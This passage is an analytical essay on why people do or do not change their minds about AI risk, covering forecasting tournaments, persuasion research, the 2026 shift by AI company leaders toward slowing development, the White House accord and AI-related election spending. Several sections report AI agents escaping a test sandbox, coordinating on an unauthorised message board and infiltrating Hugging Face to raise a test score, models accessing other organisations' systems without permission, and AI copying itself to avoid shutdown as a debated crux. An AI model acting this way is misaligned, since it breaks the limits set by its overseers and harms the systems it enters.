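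Several participants later gave mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the tournament shows, not surprisingly, that a slow exchange of written comments doesn't produce agreement.

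### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

The institute's next study dealt with some of these problems. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. This kind of project, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, is called an adversarial collaboration. Participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

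| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
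| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group moved towards the other by a fifth of its own starting estimate, which narrowed the gap between their estimates from a factor of 250 to about 170. If every further round had the same effect, it would take roughly 14 eight-week rounds to bring them together. Many participants didn't attribute the movement to the arguments.

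The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

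Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, and wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups also mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group would learn a lot from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual attempts by AI to gain power.

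These results count against ignorance as the explanation. The sceptics spent far more time on the project than most lawmakers will ever spend on AI risk, and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the report disputed part of this, pointing out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

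Financial interest seems unlikely to explain the sceptics' views, since superforecasters have little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another commenter argued that the worried side has more at stake, because people in AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Both groups showed some sign of loyalty, in that one highly informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. However, following well-informed peers can also be sensible.

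The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how most informed people would respond. A lawmaker who has read two articles and formed a mild opinion may be much easier to persuade. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

### Whether the sceptics were right

If a catastrophe requires five separate things to happen, someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with a 33% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives each 25% ends up with 0.1%. Their disagreement about the conclusion is much larger than their disagreement about any single step because the differences multiply. The sceptics in the collaboration distrusted long arguments in general, which is reasonable, since every extra step is another chance to be wrong. But the two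 sides disagree about whether catastrophe or survival should need the long argument. The concerned group could use the same arithmetic to argue that survival is unlikely if it requires many things to go right.

One commenter thought the result should worry advocates, because failing to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction is a very strong sign that an argument isn't good enough. That may overstate it, since the superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. But doubting the argument is a better first response than deciding that the superforecasters were closed-minded.

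By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the following period superforecasters again underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

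This doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people's views on long-term risk didn't differ noticeably with how well they had forecast. The sceptics in the collaboration already thought powerful AI was 90% likely this century, so faster progress removes only part of their reason for doubt.

Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel both raised their expectations of AI's impact on society between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A later survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050,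 according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which contrasts this with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades. Many informed people therefore expect AI to affect society more than they used to, but still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Different assumptions about what AI is

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where they disagreed. On extinction, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable,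 but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

If that is typical, research and experience could narrow the gap, since people can test causal claims and check forecasts. Koçak and colleagues caution that they studied the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views. A guest with shares in an AI company, for example, would presumably also talk about causes and forecasts. The easiest people to persuade may be listeners who haven't chosen a side yet.

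Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Many of the experts didn't know the basic arguments. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

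Field's data are too weak to support the suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with people's answers, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and some people surely learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. Field also gave participants a short reading, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story, and their opinions hardly moved. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

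There were only ten self-described experts at the Harvard event on MIRI's book, and none became more worried. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates of the risk, so the experts who didn't change their minds weren't necessarily opponents. Some had probably heard the argument before and already accepted it.

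### Backfire, motivated reasoning and small movements

Explaining AI risk to opponents may occasionally make them hold their views more strongly, but advocates shouldn't treat this backfire effect as normal. Nyhan and Reifler found the effect in 2010 among conservatives, who became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Wood and Porter later tested 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and couldn't find a reliable backfire effect on any of them.

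Motivated reasoning, in which people look harder for faults in evidence they dislike, is better established. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 students two studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study they agreed with was better done, and each said they had become surer of their original view. But every student saw both studies, and the students reported their own changes in view. Guess and Coppock later randomised which evidence people received in three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Evidence that people disliked did not push their views in the opposite direction.

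In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock combined many persuasion experiments and found that opposed groups usually move in the same direction, by similar small amounts. After reading an argument for a higher minimum wage, supporters and opponents both favor it slightly more and remain about as far apart as before. Neither the left nor the right seems especially resistant to evidence. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), Bowes and colleagues ran two American studies with 6,181 people and found only very small and inconsistent links between ideology and how much people changed their beliefs in response to evidence.

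People can also respond to evidence in the same way and seem not to. Suppose a new experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone who puts the risk at 20% should move to 43%, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% should move to 0.36%. The sceptic's change is barely noticeable, even though both people gave the evidence the same weight. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and a good talk doesn't provide evidence that strong.

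### How beliefs move while positions stay put

A briefing can raise a senator's estimate of AI risk without changing his vote. If he would support a costly halt only when he thinks the risk is above 10%, he will still oppose it after his estimate rises from 2% to 4%. To observers, the briefing would seem to have failed. After a few more increases his estimate might pass 10%, and his change of position would look sudden even though his estimate had risen gradually.

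People can also accept a fact without accepting an advocate's conclusion from it. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected false claims that Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs about the facts became more accurate, but they liked him just as much. A lawmaker may accept that AI is dangerous and still believe that regulation would help China, or that his voters care more about rent.

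Advocates sometimes forget that people who think the risk is low may still support precautions. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high. A 0.12% chance that eight billion people die amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths, which would justify a fair amount of testing and some expensive precautions. An advocate may do better to ask such a sceptic what he would support at 0.12% than to spend an hour trying to raise his estimate to 20%.

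### Arguing without being able to see the target

Even a careful advocate may not know whether her argument has failed. Ballantyne's *The Fog of Debate* compares arguing to shooting at tin cans while wearing a blindfold and earplugs. Some shots may hit, but the shooter can't tell which, so he can't correct his aim.

The philosopher Ballantyne lists four conditions for debaters to see clearly. They must know what the audience already thinks. The audience must understand the argument. Understanding it must justify the audience in accepting the conclusion, given their other evidence. And the debaters must read the audience's reaction correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the debaters are in the fog, whether or not they realise it.

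All four can fail in a meeting with a lawmaker. The advocate may assume he thinks AI is harmless when he thinks it is dangerous but impossible to regulate. She may say that something smarter than us would take control, which is what Ballantyne, borrowing from the philosopher John Pollock, calls an argument sketch. Only people who know the literature can fill in the missing steps. Even if he understands her perfectly, he may be right to reject the conclusion, because he has seen none of the experiments behind it. If he nods at the end, he may agree with her or may just need to get to his next meeting.

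Studies of political opponents suggest that such mistakes are common. When researchers surveyed English professors in California about which books students should read, traditionalists and their critics both exaggerated how far apart they were, and didn't realize how much they agreed even on the reading list for an introductory course. In other research that Ballantyne cites, people on each side overestimated how extreme their opponents were. People who identified most strongly with their side and put the most effort into persuading others, as many professional advocates do, were the least accurate.

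Ballantyne's argument shows that an advocate usually can't conclude from a failed meeting that an opponent is unpersuadable, though it doesn't prove that opponents can be persuaded. Asking the lawmaker to explain her case back to her, and then to say where he disagrees, would take ten minutes and resolve some of the uncertainty.

### When regulation costs someone power

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety laws, thinks explanation won't solve the main problem, which is bad incentives. A company that releases a risky model gets most of the profit and prestige, while everyone shares the danger. Executives also don't want to give up power to officials they don't know, like or trust. Everyone involved already understands these incentives reasonably well, so more explanation wouldn't remove them. He therefore regards winning the debate with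 industry lobbyists as the first and smallest step, to be followed by a fight over votes, donors and committee chairs.

This view is close to conflict theory, but it allows for another obstacle, lack of time. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves an hour a year for each proposal, before interruptions. An aide who turns down a safety bill after twenty minutes may have no interest at stake and no considered objection. He isn't really an informed opponent, and a clear explanation that fits into twenty minutes could still change his advice.

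The argument about companies is strong when applied to voluntary restraint, but weaker if executives respond to reasons about their own interests, which include staying alive. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if every company races ahead, 19% if only his own company stops, and 5% if a law slows them all down. He has little reason to stop alone, because he would give up his company to reduce the risk by one percentage point. But he has a good reason to accept the law, which reduces the risk by 15 points and binds his rivals as well. If he instead thinks the risk is 0.1% whatever anyone does, he gains almost nothing from the law. His belief about the danger therefore affects how he lobbies, and explanation might change that belief.

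An executive might still value control of his company above 15 percentage points of safety, or assume that he would be the one to handle the technology properly. Some company leaders did change position in 2026, so such people aren't immovable. Green-Lowe also complicates his own argument by estimating that his group's proposals would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its revenue. If that is right, the cost of complying can't explain much of the resistance. The rest might come from reluctance to share power, as he believes, from fear that stricter rules will follow, or from honest doubt that the rules would work.

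Green-Lowe is probably right about organisations even where he is wrong about individuals. A persuaded chief executive still has competitors, and investors and the board may replace anyone who gives up too much. Persuading executives matters most if it leads them to support a rule that applies to everyone.

### How to tell the causes apart

An advocate can't tell from a single remark why an opponent hasn't changed their mind, and for most opponents there is more than one cause. The advocate can learn more from what the opponent does over several months, especially after an objection has been answered or a prediction has turned out wrong.

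| Cause | Signs to look for | What should produce movement |
|---|---|---|
| Different background assumptions | States the opposing case fairly and keeps rejecting the same step | Evidence about that step |
| Financial or career interest | Finds a new objection each time, and is more open in private or after changing jobs | A change in what the position costs or pays |
| Group loyalty | Asks who else supports a proposal, and judges the same rule differently when the other party suggests it | A trusted member of the group going first |
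| Reasonable doubt about speculation | Accepts the logic but gives it little weight, and says in advance what would be convincing | A demonstration or incident of that kind |

The most useful question an advocate can ask an opponent is what would change his mind, if the advocate writes down the answer and returns to it later. Someone with honest doubts might say he would worry if an independent group found a model copying itself to avoid being shut down. If a group does find this and he then asks for different evidence, self-interest or loyalty becomes a more likely explanation for his opposition. Changing his answer once isn't conclusive, because people often discover what they think only when they see the evidence, and the finding may be flawed.

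Advocates can also too easily see signs of self-interest or loyalty in people they dislike. A lawmaker may raise a new objection because the answer to his first one was bad. Before deciding that his mind can't be changed, the advocate could ask someone who shares the lawmaker's politics but not his position to make the case to him. If he listens to that person, the problem was who had been making the case.

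The advocate should also say what would change her own mind. The concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration agreed that they would worry less if, by 2030, AI had not developed the dangerous capabilities they expected. If she can't name anything that would lower her own estimate of the risk, she has no good way to tell whether she or the lawmaker is the one who won't listen.

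## Incidents, insiders and the change of position by AI company leaders in 2026

Argument seemed unlikely to move the heads of the leading AI companies, since several had signed the 2023 statement and continued development anyway. Then, on 12 September 2026, leaders at four companies said within nine hours that development should slow down. If new evidence changed their minds, advocates have a good reason to keep explaining incidents to people like them. But if the executives were mainly afraid of Congress, pressure changed their position, and a better explanation might have achieved very little.

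### The months before September

Some executives' positions had been shifting for a while. At Davos in January, several said it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. That month, Amodei took the risks seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) but complained that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. In early June his company, Anthropic, called for a slowdown or suspension of AI development.

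The Hugging Face incident followed in July. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its AI had broken out of a confined environment during testing, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The aim was apparently to score higher on an internal test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that several agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

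Within days, 1,134 people working in AI, including Amodei, signed a letter to the US government. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the government to make sure AI development could be slowed later if AI began to improve itself faster than people could understand or control. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In late July, Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

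Anthropic and Meta had problems as well as OpenAI. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes both him and Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced two days later that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered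 more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Advocates had said much the same for years, but Coxon had helped build the models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the general public that week and describes a surge of anger in Congress.

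In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his position. The first is that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

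Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, not stopping the training of new ones.

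Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he writes that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. If that lead is six months, an agreement among democracies would allow a delay of at most six months, and the rest of the year or two would depend on the Chinese government.

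The endorsements came quickly, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes.

| Leader | Position on 12 September | What he committed to | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 a.m. | Companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | What "slow" would mean in practice, and the two steps that need other companies and governments |
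| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI, about 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | Whether his company would change anything |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 12:30 p.m. | Agreed on the need to pace development | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | How much slower OpenAI would go |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 7 p.m. | The direction is correct | Nothing specific | The details, which he said "need working through" |

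Altman also told Fortune on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also published a policy statement some days before the essay, supporting mandatory national safety requirements and international ways to decide when development should slow or stop.

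Musk's endorsement was less of a reversal than Berkowitz suggests. Berkowitz writes that it was a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, but Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems.

### The people who did not join

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes him as more optimistic about AI's future, and reports that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. In July, Meta had signed a letter with Nvidia and Microsoft that presented openly downloadable models as the path to safety. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the underlying dispute as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Someone who thinks spreading it is safer could reasonably worry that a slowdown run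 by a few leading companies would leave the technology in too few hands.

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned that China would catch up while American companies waited. Late that Saturday night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was an "election-season psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

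Many people who wanted AI regulated shared some of that suspicion. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thought the critical barrier to a pause was that few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans did not trust AI executives.

Trump responded on Sunday 13 September that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". He agreed that the government could put up some guardrails, but his main concern was staying ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

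### From dismissal to the White House accord

The administration had been divided over AI safety since at least the spring. In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but the plan fell through hours before the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributes this to objections from a top adviser and some technology executives, and adds that Trump had never much wanted to regulate AI. But more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to him that week asking the government to test and approve powerful models, according to Fortune (2026). In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release.

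Trump's public position hadn't changed by late September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasts it even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the name, it covers today's leading models. Trump had signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of protection:

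1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open putting its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The vice president said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks, however, treated the work as finished, writes Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of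 accelerating ambition*.

Zuckerberg also signed the accord. At the White House he supported the audits and controls as a way to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He could do this and still oppose a slowdown, because the accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

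Trump seems to have made a small political concession, with no sign that his beliefs changed. If he had come to fear a catastrophe, he would presumably have wanted some power to stop a dangerous model, and he didn't ask for any. He had reasons to offer something, since his approval rating was at record lows before the midterm elections and part of his own movement wanted testing. His offer was close to what he already preferred, and two of the companies had already promised to let in outside evaluators. Still, he went from dismissing the fears to hosting a ceremony about controlling AI that hacks other people's systems, and the December deadlines make the promises easier to check.

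### What the companies did next

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly kept their promise about evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

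After the midterms, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the most advanced development more generally. Amodei said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, so his position remains far from MIRI's.

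On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He published Anthropic's figures anyway and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

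This proposal is more serious than anything Altman endorsed in September, because a limit on capability could stop a company from releasing a profitable model. But nobody has agreed to a limit yet, and the companies can argue about the measure for a long time.

It is hard to say whether either company has slowed down. OpenAI presented many new products on the day of the accord, and people outside the company were using Astra by October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. None of this breaks a promise, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and Altman had said only that it should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Checking that requires knowing how fast the companies would have gone without the slowdown, which the embedded evaluators may be able to find out but customers and voters can't.

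### Five explanations and what each predicts

People have explained the September statements in at least five ways, each of which leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Who should have moved | When | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of argument | Those who had taken the argument seriously for longest | Gradually, whatever was in the news | As far as the argument leads, perhaps to a halt |
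| New evidence | Anyone who understood the incidents, at any company | Soon after July | In proportion to the danger the incidents revealed |
| A trusted insider | Coxon's colleagues and others who respected his judgment | After 8 September | Towards leaving the race he described |
| Fear of harsher laws | Any company that Congress might regulate | As Congress grew angry, and before 3 November | Far enough to head off a ban |
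| Commercial advantage | Companies that would gain from slower competition | When a slowdown suited their position | Towards rules that cost rivals more |

Past support for warnings about AI risk is a good predictor of which leaders changed position. The four leaders who spoke up on 12 September had each signed either the 2023 statement or the pause letter, while Zuckerberg, the main holdout among the companies, had not signed the statement. But years of argument alone don't explain the timing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that warnings had circulated for a decade without producing a reckoning on this scale. The arguments most likely prepared some people to take an incident seriously.

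New evidence explains the timing in July and August, when the insiders' letter, Altman's remarks and the Astra decision all followed the incident within weeks. Amodei gives the same explanation. Anthropic's call in June came before the incident, but that does little to weaken this explanation, because Amodei says faster progress had also worried him. Meta is harder to explain this way, since it had an incident of its own and Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown. Either the evidence persuaded only people who were already worried, or something besides evidence separated Zuckerberg from the others.

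Coxon's resignation is less convincing as a direct cause of the leaders' change of position. Amodei had signed the insiders' letter in July, and Pachocki had warned against racing two days before Coxon quit. A plan to let outsiders work inside the company probably took more than four days to prepare. Amodei doesn't list Coxon among his reasons, though a chief executive might not want to credit an employee who had just accused him of gambling with people's lives. Other insiders had failed to persuade executives at OpenAI, who dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu describes. Coxon may have mattered most by angering the public and Congress, in which case his explanation worked on the executives as political pressure.

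Fear of harsher laws explains the company leaders' behaviour in September better than in the summer. By September, lawmakers were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Two of the four leaders promised nothing specific, which supports this reading. However, Anthropic's policy chief responded to the essay by asking for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for such a law, although it might well prefer one to a ban. Amodei and OpenAI also made their more detailed proposals after the elections, when a pre-election manoeuvre would no longer have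 been needed, though they may have expected the next Congress to be just as angry.

Some facts support the commercial explanation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk had a reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. But OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic, also endorsed the slowdown and delayed its own share sale. A company in second place also gains if the leader slows down, but if a slowdown benefits both companies, we can infer very little about their motives from their support for it. Commercial interest better explains why the commitments stopped where they did. Accepting outside evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving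 up a lead, and no company volunteered to give up a lead alone.

The most plausible account combines several of these. Years of argument had made some leaders receptive, and the summer's evidence persuaded them. Public anger, which Coxon increased, then probably made them say so jointly in September. Commercial competition limited what they were willing to promise.

### Why one episode cannot settle the cause

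It is hard to tell whether new evidence or political pressure changed the executives' positions, because the Hugging Face incident contributed to both. It gave the executives new evidence, but it also gave Congress something to investigate and gave Coxon's warning more force. Without the incident, the political pressure might also have been much weaker, so nobody can observe the effect of either one alone.

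The four leaders also aren't independent tests of whether explanation changes minds. Once Amodei and Musk had spoken, Altman and Hassabis would have looked reckless disagreeing, and posting a sentence of support was easy. The leaders' stated reasons are some evidence, but an executive who was afraid of Congress would have a strong motive to talk about safety instead.

Even a careful observer should therefore change their mind only a little. Suppose someone starts out thinking that new evidence and fear of Congress are equally likely to be the main cause. They judge that the events of September had a 60% chance of happening if the cause was evidence, and a 50% chance if it was fear. They should now put the chance that it was evidence at about 55%, which is too small a change to justify reorganising a campaign.

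Later events could help distinguish between the explanations. If the companies slow down after a serious incident, even though no election is near and Congress is busy with something else, that would suggest the evidence changed their position. If they drop their commitments once lawmakers lose interest, fear of laws becomes a more likely explanation. If a company accepted a limit while a rival refused, its decision would be hard to explain by commercial advantage. Internal documents could also help, particularly drafts of Amodei's essay from before 8 September.

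## Political pressure through elections, lobbying and protest

Nobody can yet say whether evidence or fear of Congress moved the AI company leaders in September 2026. Elections are easier to study, because American campaigns have to report most of their spending and the results are public. In 2026, two rival donor networks spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence which politicians would write the rules for AI.

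### How pressure works without persuasion

A congressman who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction may still vote for mandatory testing if opposing it would hurt his chances of re-election. Another may leave a briefing badly frightened and vote against testing anyway, because an industry super PAC would otherwise pay for his opponent's advertisements.

Politicians worry about losing elections, but also about losing help from lobbying groups. A group that drafts amendments and finds witnesses saves a congressional office weeks of work, and it can take that help elsewhere. Protest mostly affects a company's public standing, since few executives want recruits to walk past a demonstration on the way to an interview. Laws create legal exposure, so a chief executive has to comply even if he or she thinks the whole subject is silly. The RAISE Act, for example, requires big AI companies to publish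 their safety procedures and report serious misuse of their models, as its sponsor explains in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026).

Threats can also influence people who never become targets. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. At that price, the $100 million it started with would pay for about 12 such campaigns, enough to target roughly 2% of the 535 members of Congress. The method works only if the rest worry about being next. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, said these strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

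### The two networks

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the group's non-profit arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national rules to replace them.

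Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's educational work can free other donations for campaigning.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and both had strong results by the summer. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and Bores was the only one who had lost. But AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win even without help.

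The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91%, but that rate is misleading because its candidate was the favourite in most of them. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It therefore won just over half of the races where its money could have mattered.

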